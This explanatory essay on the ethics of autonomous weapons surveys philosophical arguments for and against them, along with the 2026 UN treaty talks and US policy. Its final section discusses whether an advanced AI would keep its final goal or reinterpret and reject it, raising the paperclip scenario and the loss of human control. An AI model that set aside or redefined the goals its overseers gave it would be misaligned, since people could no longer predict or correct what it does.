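A weapon might save lives overall and still be unfair to the people it endangers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) examine this problem using an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among several policies.

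| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people by endangering a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Cut everyone's risk, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

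Endangering a few leads to fewer deaths than cutting everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others will be safer. Those people could reasonably object. Nobody could make the same objection to cutting risk unequally, because everyone is safer than before.

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal cut. The side that owns the robots removes its soldiers from danger, while civilians on the other side still face some risk. Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using the robots. A force that includes them must put those civilians at less risk of being unjustly killed than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. If the robots meet both conditions, their use can be permissible even though they will sometimes kill civilians by mistake.

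They compare this with a village that often floods. A dam exposes the villagers to a new danger, because it might collapse, but they have reason to welcome it if it makes them less likely to drown. The comparison works for civilians already caught up in a war, but not for people who would have been at peace if their enemy had not had robots.

### Sparing the soldiers

Another argument is based on soldiers' own safety. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft, because they should not expose soldiers to needless risk. Just as a bomb squad with a suitable robot should not send a person to defuse a bomb, an air force pursuing a just aim should not risk a pilot's life if an uninhabited aircraft could do the job as well.

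Strawser's duty supports remote control just as well as autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada is already out of the enemy's reach, so replacing her with software would not protect her from attack. In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riesen (2022) argues that autonomous weapons also reduce psychological and moral risk to soldiers and would-be soldiers. The pilot in Nevada may be traumatised by what she sees on her screen, or may kill someone she should have spared and have to live with it.

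Riesen limits his argument to wars that are otherwise just and weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Even then, an autonomous weapon may not remove all the moral risk. Someone still has to send it, and that person may feel guilty when it kills a child. If nobody feels guilty, the army may have protected its soldiers from distress by removing the guilt that a child's death deserves.

The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* argues that the United States has a moral imperative to use such weapons to protect its troops and improve the chance of military success, and criticises the Pentagon's approval process as bureaucratic and slow. But on Riesen's argument, the duty to use a weapon depends on its reliability. A careful approval process is one way to find out whether a weapon is reliable, so speeding up approval could weaken the case for using it.

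### Automating the rule of law

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) that a commitment to the rule of law requires automation. In his view, the purpose of the rule of law is for people to live by impartial principles for everyone's benefit. Human judges, police officers and soldiers are biased, tired and weak-willed, so they apply those principles badly. Programmers can work without pressure while colleagues, legislators and interest groups check their work for bias. The machine they produce could then apply the principles in the same way in the middle of a battle.

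MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use donated weapons to take revenge on their religious enemies. If the government sent autonomous weapons that it had programmed, it might help its allies win without giving them the means to commit a massacre. The weapons would need only the competence for their own role, not an understanding of all of morality, just as police officers don't need to write laws and privates don't need to plan campaigns.

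Law needs interpretation, which is an obvious difficulty for machines. MacIntosh accepts that much of law may be argument about ambiguous rules, but he thinks machines could manage well enough. A mechanical judge could pick at random from the interpretations offered by the parties until it found one it could defend from statutes and earlier cases. The result might look like an acceptable verdict.

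The argument for choosing at random between defensible interpretations is less convincing for weapons. Gros and colleagues describe a soldier with orders to spare civilians and to neutralise anyone who is armed, who then meets an armed civilian. If one defensible interpretation would spare a farmer carrying a rifle and another would not, choosing between them at random would be reckless, because nobody can reverse a killing the way a court can correct a bad verdict on appeal.

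MacIntosh also concedes that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that no legal rule covers every such case. A robot that always obeyed the law would therefore not fully understand it. To participate fully in law, it would also have to participate fully in morality. Drawing on Kant, MacIntosh says a full moral agent must be able to choose actions because they are right, justify its choices to others, learn from its moral mistakes, and have ends of its own. He allows that a machine without feelings might manage some of this if it were disposed to avoid goals that would frustrate other agents. But he doubts that anything without an emotional stake in its ends could be a full moral agent, and concludes that "a fully moral and legal agent must care."

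Arkin's drone doesn't care about anything. It cannot select its own ends, so by MacIntosh's standard it could not be held accountable in place of its makers and the people who deployed it. It also could not recognise that a lawful order was too cruel to carry out. Giving it ends and feelings might solve this problem but would create others, since such robots might have claims to votes and resources. MacIntosh admits this might cancel out the reason for automating the law. His argument therefore works best for limited tasks in which people have already decided what the law requires and a decent person is unlikely to refuse to obey it.

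### Comparing robots with assisted humans

All of these arguments show only that armies may, or should, use autonomous weapons if the weapons perform well enough, which usually means better than unaided soldiers. But armies could also give soldiers the machine's help and let the soldiers decide whether to attack.

Much of what Arkin values in robots does not require them to decide when to use lethal force. A remotely operated vehicle can wait at a checkpoint without risking a soldier's life. A person can use its sensors and recordings, and an ethical governor could check a human's proposed attack as easily as a robot's. Suppose soldiers approve 10 per cent of proposed unlawful attacks and the governor approves 5 per cent. If their errors are independent and an attack requires approval from both, only 0.5 per cent of the unlawful attacks will go ahead. Requiring both approvals would also block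 more lawful attacks, and the benefit would shrink if soldiers began to approve whatever the governor approved.

Defenders reply that a human is not always available or quick enough. Müller mentions a German system for protecting tanks that reacts in less than 400 milliseconds, and points out that remote control may be impossible under water. Remote human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. Arkin cites abuses involving remotely piloted drones and warns of "numbed killing" by operators far from their victims.

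The argument from speed is strongest for stopping a missile, when there is no time to ask anyone and the target is not a person. It is much weaker for a drone that follows a suspect for hours, since an operator usually has time to review the evidence. Simpson and Müller's second condition, that the risk to civilians must be as low as is technologically feasible, also favours humans assisted by technology wherever they do better than robots. A robot that kills fewer civilians than a frightened soldier with a rifle does not meet this condition if a calm operator with the same sensors as the robot would kill fewer still.

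A robot does not need to protect itself, which can also count against letting it kill. Soldiers often shoot because someone is about to shoot them. A robot that can risk being shot could sometimes disarm or capture an enemy instead, and the more expendable the robot is, the harder it is to show that killing was necessary.

### Cheaper force and more wars

Even a very accurate weapon could increase the number of wrongful deaths if armies used it more often. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks a year and wrongly kills two civilians in every 100 attacks, or 20 a year. It then switches to robots that wrongly kill one civilian in every 100 attacks. If the robots are so cheap and safe to use that commanders order 3,000 attacks a year, they will wrongly kill 30 civilians. Since the robots halve the deaths per attack, the total falls only if the army carries out fewer than 2,000 attacks a year.

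Simpson and Müller's first condition takes some of this into account, because it concerns civilians' overall risk from an army's operations, not the risk from each attack. But the condition compares one way of fighting a war with another. For people whose country would not otherwise have been attacked, the relevant comparison is with peace. Simpson and Müller call the worry that such weapons make governments too ready to go to war the "threshold objection", and accept that it is serious. They also acknowledge that concentrating so much power in robots' owners could let a government fight without popular support and make soldiers' refusal to fight in unjust wars less effective.

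Müller agrees that autonomous weapons may make wars more likely in the short run. Leaders face less opposition at home when fewer of their soldiers die, and they can keep a low-level conflict going for longer. But he says the same is true of any weapon that lets one side attack from a safe distance, including David's sling and the crossbow, which a church council banned in 1139 for use against Christians. He argues that the risk of war falls again once the other side has the weapon too. He also thinks autonomous weapons add little to the temptation to go to war that remotely controlled ones already create.

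His historical argument is not entirely convincing. Armies that both have slings still have men in range of the stones, but robots would let each government fight with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, so part of the temptation remains even when both sides have them. The comparison with remote control is stronger, although it assumes that armies would use about as many autonomous weapons as remotely controlled ones. An air force needs people to fly remotely piloted drones, but it could launch many more autonomous drones than it had pilots for.

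Making force easier to use is not always bad. A government that will not risk its soldiers might send robots to stop a massacre abroad or to help defend an invaded country. Whether autonomous weapons would do more to help such victims or to tempt aggressors depends largely on who owns them. Müller expected the first owners to be the United States, China and Russia. He accepts that the consequences would certainly be bad if such weapons became cheap and easy to obtain, and he wants governments to prevent this.

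## The case for keeping lethal decisions with humans

Suppose Müller is right, and an army that sends robots kills half as many civilians as one that sends soldiers. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object, because their main concerns are who answers for a death that a machine decided on, whether the machine understood what it means to take a life, and whether it had a proper reason to fire. Diplomats have argued about such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they failed to agree even to negotiate a binding treaty.

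### Who answers for the killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a military aircraft with an advanced artificial intelligence in control. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try her for a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to take the pilot's place in the dock and finds nobody:

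1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they cannot fully predict or control what the machine will do.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because her orders do not fully determine what the machine does.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer, so punishing it would make no sense.
5. Nobody else is left, so armies may not use such weapons.

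Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. Sparrow accepts that people can be to blame when a weapon goes wrong. Careless programmers are at fault, and an officer who knows that a weapon sometimes hits the wrong target accepts that risk when she uses it. His argument concerns machines so autonomous that neither explanation applies. He compares them to child soldiers, who cannot be held fully responsible for what they do but are not mere tools of the adults who armed them.

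John Danaher describes a related "retribution gap". The families of the dead soldiers would want someone to suffer for the bombing, but the robot is not fit for punishment and no human fully deserves to be punished. Hooker's strict liability would compensate the families without giving them a culprit.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks the gap appears largely because writers imagine the robot acting alone. He distinguishes several levels of agency. The simplest agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced one also follows rules, and a still more advanced one does so under an authority that can stop it. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and defend or change its conduct. Nyholm places driverless cars and military robots just below this level, roughly alongside a small child.

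Whether a supervised agent is acting on its own depends on whose idea the activity was. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves, they are gardening together, even if she does all the raking. Nyholm then imagines an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible rather than the child.

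A military robot is like the child with the rake or the gun. Officers set its goals and will stop using it if it serves them badly, and engineers keep adjusting its software to suit the officers. Nyholm concludes that the hard question is which of these people bears the most responsibility. He suggests asking who can start or stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who can best monitor it, and who broadly understands how it works.

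Different people may choose a robot's ends and its means, and they may disagree about who is responsible. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some of the responsibility. When a man died that May in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible". An air force and its supplier could similarly dispute responsibility for the bombed column. Nyholm says that with a privately owned driverless car, the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means, but he does not try to settle how they should divide the blame.

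His reply is convincing about goals but weaker about supervision. An officer who withdraws a robot after a massacre may prevent the next one, but she did not usefully supervise the robot during the first. Nyholm briefly makes a point that better supports blaming her. Someone who chooses to use equipment that she knows is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, so being unable to predict or control that harm is not enough to excuse her.

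Suppose tests show that a drone attacks surrendering soldiers once in every thousand missions, and a general orders 5,000 missions. She can expect about five such attacks, and she is responsible for accepting that number even though she can't know which missions they will happen on. But accepting a risk is a different wrong from choosing to kill surrendering soldiers, and a court might convict her of a lesser crime than a pilot who made that choice. Part of Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore remains. It would be widest if thorough tests had shown no such fault and the drone attacked surrendering soldiers anyway. But human soldiers also make reasonable mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and few people conclude that it is wrong for armies to use them.

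Nyholm also appeals to command responsibility. In international criminal law, this doctrine makes a commander liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits robots awkwardly because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. A prosecutor might do better to charge the commander directly with launching an attack whose effects she could not limit. Either way, the case would depend on what she knew about the weapon.

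Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to make sure that commanders know enough. She argues that people struggle to supervise machines as they run when there are many at once, when they act too fast, or when they act so slowly that attention drifts. She models her solution on the advance care directive, in which a patient records the treatment she wants in case she later becomes unable to decide. A commander would approve an "advance control directive" after long experience of the system in training, trials and simulation. The simulations would slow down fast encounters and speed up long voyages so that the commander could judge the machine's choices at a human pace.

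This would make it much harder for a commander to plead ignorance. But the medical comparison is imperfect, because a patient decides about her own body, while the commander's directive would determine what happens to people who never agreed to it. Simulations also cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet the legal and ethical concerns about them.

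Nyholm accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. He takes this as a reason to build only machines that people can control and update, or at least stop.

### Killing without grasping what a life is worth

Some critics think that victims deserve more than a general who accepts full responsibility for every death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill is legitimate only if it involves a human who has enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and who can answer for the result. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. Both positions rest on the idea that nobody should die by the decision of something that cannot grasp what a life is worth.

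Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, bases the case for keeping lethal decisions with humans on Kant's idea of dignity, the worth of something that nothing can replace. A machine has no sense of dignity, freedom or its own worth, so it cannot value any of them. It also faces no moral dilemmas. A soldier can question an order or break a rule, but on Ulgen's account a machine goes against its rules only when it malfunctions or someone has programmed it badly. It does not deliberate, which she considers vital for understanding the consequences of an attack and keeping it proportionate.

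Kant thought that even wrongdoers have dignity, and Ulgen also applies Kant's ethics to unlawful combatants and unjust enemies. The argument therefore applies to enemy fighters as much as to bystanders, so a robot that never hit a civilian could still wrong the soldiers it killed.

The dignity argument depends on whether someone who can understand the worth of a life made the decision to kill. Like robots, shells and mines do not grasp that worth, yet few people think artillery insults its victims for that reason. The argument is consistent with this because a gunner, rather than the shell, decides where to fire, and he can understand what he is doing.

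Mines are a harder case for the dignity argument. Once buried, a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, whereas a robot with a camera at least observes its target before attacking. Defenders of the argument can accept this and condemn mines too. Most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although the campaign for it focused mainly on the harm that mines do to civilians, often long after a war has ended.

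Long-range artillery is also a harder case for the dignity argument than it first seems. A gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there, so he has considered a target but no particular person. If that is enough to respect their dignity, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the fighters in a certain valley may have done enough too. Ulgen herself says that the humans who choose a machine's rules are responsible for making it comply with Kant's imperative. It is unclear why they could not also supply the understanding that the machine lacks.

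The best argument for keeping lethal decisions with humans is probably that robots would be deciding about a category of people, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint can look at one man and notice that he is only frightened. The soldier may not bother to look, or may shoot out of hatred. Ulgen stresses that Kant's ethics depends on people's capacity for rational conduct, not on how rationally they behave, so a Kantian could say that the soldier at least had the capacity to do better, though that may not comfort his victim.

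The argument from dignity is hardest to defend when respecting dignity means more people die. If robots would kill half as many civilians as human soldiers, an army that keeps its soldiers for the sake of dignity accepts deaths it could have prevented. Ulgen rejects comparing death tolls in this way because she thinks moral rules do not depend on the good that breaking them might do. People who do compare them can still give dignity some weight, but they would need to explain why it should outweigh those deaths.

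The argument concerns the dignity of the people targeted, so it most clearly supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants. It is not an objection to a gun that shoots down missiles.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Strawser has also argued that commanders have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft where they can. The three describe a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys the law and shoots only people whom a decent soldier would also have shot, but it still seems wrong to send him.

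Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take the racist to show that it matters why someone kills as well as whom he kills. A soldier should fire because, for example, the man in his sights is about to kill innocent people. To act for a reason like that, an agent must have beliefs and desires, or at least be able to see a fact as counting in favour of an action. They deny that machines have such states of mind. An autonomous weapon does not hate anyone, but it cannot fire for the right reasons either, so it is more like a soldier unmoved by moral considerations than like the racist. They also argue that no list of rules could capture moral judgement, which would be a problem for Arkin's governor.

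They treat the lack of right reasons as one consideration among others, which saving enough lives could outweigh. This seems correct. If the racist were the only person available to guard a village and could be relied on to shoot only attackers, the villagers would want him to guard it.

One could reply that the commander's reasons are what matter. The racist has his own purpose, which his army uses, whereas a weapon with autonomy of means has only the final goal its commander gave it. If she sends it to protect a village, she already has the right reason. But her reason may not extend to the weapon's last decision. She knows why she wants the attackers stopped, but she may not know why the weapon identified this man as an attacker. This gap grows as she specifies less. It is small if she orders the weapon to destroy the radars in one valley, but an order to weaken the enemy leaves the weapon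 almost everything to decide.

A robot with autonomy of ends might escape the objection. If it cared about the villagers and shot a gunman because he was about to fire on them, it would act for the same reason as a good soldier. But it would need good ends and some understanding of why they were good, since a robot that chose its own goals and simply liked hunting people would be no better than the racist. This is close to MacIntosh's requirement that a full moral agent care, and a robot that met it might also grasp what a life is worth.

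However, such a robot would bring back Sparrow's problem. Nyholm's reply depends on people setting a robot's goals, and nobody would have set this one's. In his terms, it would be like the child who plays on her own initiative. People could perhaps hold the robot itself responsible if it understood blame and could answer for its actions. But then it would be very like a soldier. It might refuse to fight, and the army might wrong it by sending it into battle. Gros and colleagues point out that armies want robots partly because they can control the robots' goals. The right-reasons objection therefore still applies to the weapons that armies are likely to want.

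### What counts as human control

Campaigners and many states want a rule that would keep the use of force under "meaningful human control", a term that is easy to support while it remains undefined. Devitt calls the term contentious, partly because "meaningful" is subjective and partly because some people wonder why "control" alone isn't enough. She also observes that people tend to say a human is in meaningful control of a machine when the human is morally and legally responsible for decisions made with it. This standard is nearly circular, since control is supposed to explain why the human is responsible.

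Asaro's conditions, which include time to deliberate, are more informative than a rule that a human must approve every attack. If targeting software proposes 1,200 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, she has three seconds per target. She would satisfy the rule but would not have time to deliberate. Some defence companies advertise "kill chain acceleration", which means moving from detecting a target to attacking it faster than human thought allows. Devitt, however, notes that armed forces have used software to control weapons for more than 40 years.

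The ICRC said in 2021 that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to intervene or switch them off in time. This is stricter than the responsibility argument requires. Devitt's advance directive might make a commander responsible for an attack she could no longer stop. The directive would do much less to meet the dignity argument, because the commander could not have considered the person the weapon later killed when she approved the directive.

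### The expert group's elements

The diplomacy takes place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would become a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

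The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but considers this characterization a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components with a functional link to the weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together.

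In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody may be able to say in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" could cover equipment that might contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of sensors and software that are not themselves weapons.

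Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes parts of the report from the talks. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts, and the final text does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It applies only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, while earlier drafts referred to all international law. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Росія не зняла заперечень*, adds that the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

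These cuts also affect the philosophical arguments. The claims about dignity and right reasons are ethical, so they have little place in a text confined to the laws of war. Heyns argued from human rights law, which also applies when police use force in peacetime. Removing predictability and traceability from the text makes it harder to establish what a programmer or commander could have known, and Sparrow doubts that either can be held responsible for what they could not have known.

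Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, accused several states of trying to gradually water down the text. But Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* reports that she regarded the reaffirmed need for human control as the decisive point. By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or about 55 per cent of its membership.

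### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by vote instead. In October 2026 it approved a resolution, backed by 163 states, calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty hoped this would put pressure on the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

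Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. It accused the European Union of politicising the talks and demanded limits on the participation of the EU and non-governmental organisations, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*. By Friday, the last scheduled day, campaigners were warning of an "Oppenheimer moment", as Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported.

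In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. He writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, so his wording is not neutral, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed.

| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
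| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or one or more instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could still be a binding protocol. Because the group also works by consensus, any member can block a binding protocol.

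Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", the Turkish news site Anews reported. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the veto they wanted. Both can be right, because the process might produce a treaty in 2028 but also allows two more years of delay.

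Russia's stated reason is that humanitarian law already regulates these weapons. Müller made much the same point against a special ban. But the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants without specifying how much of that judgement a machine may do. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russian delegation had drawn out the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

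The United States defended autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the expert group, arguing that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. In November 2026 its delegation said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at an Asia-Pacific summit, but the delegation would not accept a binding treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American suggestion to spend five years agreeing a mandate, pointing out that states can agree a whole treaty in 15 months.

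Like Russia and the United States, Israel opposed the binding approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a political agreement without legal force. РБК-Україна lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted negotiators to finish within a year. Estimates of the number of states in favour of binding rules range from 95 to just over 100. That is well below the 163 that supported the First Committee's resolution, perhaps because the resolution calls for "an instrument" without specifying its legal force.

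The ICRC is mainly concerned that users of autonomous weapons have difficulty anticipating and limiting the weapons' effects. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. After the conference, the ICRC expressed regret over a missed opportunity.

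Campaigners want similar prohibitions and give more reasons for them. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the erosion of accountability. They also said that armies were reportedly already testing and deploying such weapons, so a late treaty would have to change established military practice. The UN human rights office and Müller also worry that armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

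States that want binding rules could now negotiate them elsewhere. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as an alternative forum. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the convention in the 1990s and negotiated their own treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way could have strong prohibitions, but it would not bind the countries best able to build the weapons unless they signed it.

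### American policy and the AI companies

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, which Devitt quotes, defines these weapons much as the Asser Institute does and explicitly includes those that an operator watches and can override. The directive doesn't ban any of them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many proposed weapons before development and again before use.

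The directive's word "appropriate" is more flexible than "meaningful", and "judgment" requires less than "control". A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, then leave it to find its own targets. The directive therefore fits Devitt's idea of command in advance much better than the ICRC's demand for timely intervention.

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It used "fully autonomous" in the unsupervised sense, to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic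 challenged the label in court.

Anthropic's reasons were closer to Arkin's than to Sparrow's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the department make them more reliable. He did not argue that machines can never have the standing to kill, so better technology could in principle remove his objection.

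OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days and said that it, too, ruled out directing autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower, barring the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a human to approve each target, so that clause may permit much of what Anthropic refused.

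## Could a robot have ends of its own, and would they be good?

The weapons that diplomats argued over in Geneva take their final goals from people. Several prominent writers on AI think that robots will never have ends of their own, because a rational machine would never replace its original final goal. Their critics reply that a machine intelligent enough to understand its goal could also reject it. If the critics are right, it matters a great deal which goal the machine would choose instead.

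### The finality argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who all wrote early and influential warnings about advanced AI, hold that a rational agent keeps its final goal. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent has a final goal and judges every possible action by how well it serves that goal.
2. Changing the final goal is itself a possible action, so the agent judges it in the same way.
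3. After the change, the agent would no longer work towards the old goal, so the change makes success less likely.
4. No other goal can justify this loss, because nothing ranks above a final goal.
5. The agent therefore never changes its final goal.

Suppose a rescue drone's final goal is to deliver as much insulin as possible, and it can rewrite its own program. It expects to make 1,000 deliveries next year if it keeps this goal. If it rewrote itself to map glaciers, it would make 200 excellent maps and no deliveries. The drone decides using its current goal, which counts only deliveries, so it compares 1,000 with 0 and keeps the goal. In rare cases, it should agree to change. If the rescue service promised to buy ten more insulin drones in return for this one switching to mapping, the drone should accept, but only because the deal serves its old goal.

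People seem to change their final goals, as when a campaigner gives up politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a single final goal. Evolution and society left her with a jumble of impulses, and different ones prevailed at different times. Engineers can avoid this in a machine by giving it one well-defined goal.

If the argument is right, builders have reason for both fear and hope. Bostrom imagines a machine with the goal of making paper clips that becomes far more intelligent than people and turns the whole universe into paper clips, because nothing gives it a reason to stop. By the same logic, a machine given the goal of serving humanity would serve humanity for ever, provided its makers had stated that goal correctly at the start.

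### Understanding a goal and accepting it

In his 2020 reply, Totschnig argues that nobody can rule out a machine with autonomy of ends, which he calls "full autonomy", though he does not claim that anyone could build one today. He disputes the finality argument's assumption that an agent's goals are entirely separate from its beliefs about the world. In his view, those beliefs affect both how the agent understands its goal and whether it considers the goal valid.

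The paper clip machine shows how meaning can shift. Steve Petersen, who defended the contented laundry robot, raised the problem in 2017. Once the machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it together, it is unclear whether the next piece of bent wire is still a paper clip. If a paper clip has to be able to hold paper, the wire is not one, and the machine would have had reason to stop long before it converted the universe.

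Petersen thought makers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects were for. Totschnig thinks even this would fail, because the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and those terms depend on theories of physics. If the theories turned out to be wrong or confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it as meaningless.

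He compares this with receiving an order that uses terms from obsolete science, such as "aether", "phlogiston" or "vital force". For example, a chemist in 1775 might have told a machine to remove the phlogiston from the air of a sickroom. Chemists then believed that burning objects released this substance. A machine that knew modern chemistry could conclude that it could not carry out the order, because phlogiston does not exist. Or it could work out what the chemist would have wanted if he had known this, and pump in oxygen, which Joseph Priestley took to be air without phlogiston. Judges face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

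Totschnig concludes that a machine that keeps reinterpreting its goal is in effect deciding for itself what the goal is. This may go too far, because the machine that pumps in oxygen is still trying to do what the chemist wanted, much as a good nurse interprets a doctor's hasty note. But Totschnig's point about control still holds. If people cannot predict how a machine will come to see the world, they cannot predict what it will do with a goal such as "serve humanity", even if the wording of the goal never changes.

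Totschnig's argument about validity is more ambitious. A driverless car knows only about traffic, so it will never doubt the point of driving. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, and would know that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it. Totschnig concludes that the machine would adopt whichever goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

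A defender of the finality argument can accept that the machine would understand all this. It might know that people expect goals to rest on values, and that its own goal came from a stationery company that did not foresee the consequences. But the machine judges actions by the number of paper clips they produce, and knowing this gives it no reason to produce fewer. Similarly, people who learn that they like sugar because it was scarce for their ancestors mostly go on liking it. Totschnig therefore also has to claim that an agent will drop a goal when it sees no ground for it. He treats this as part of understanding what a goal is. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would call it a human habit that a machine need not share.

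### Imperfect reasoners and complicated goals

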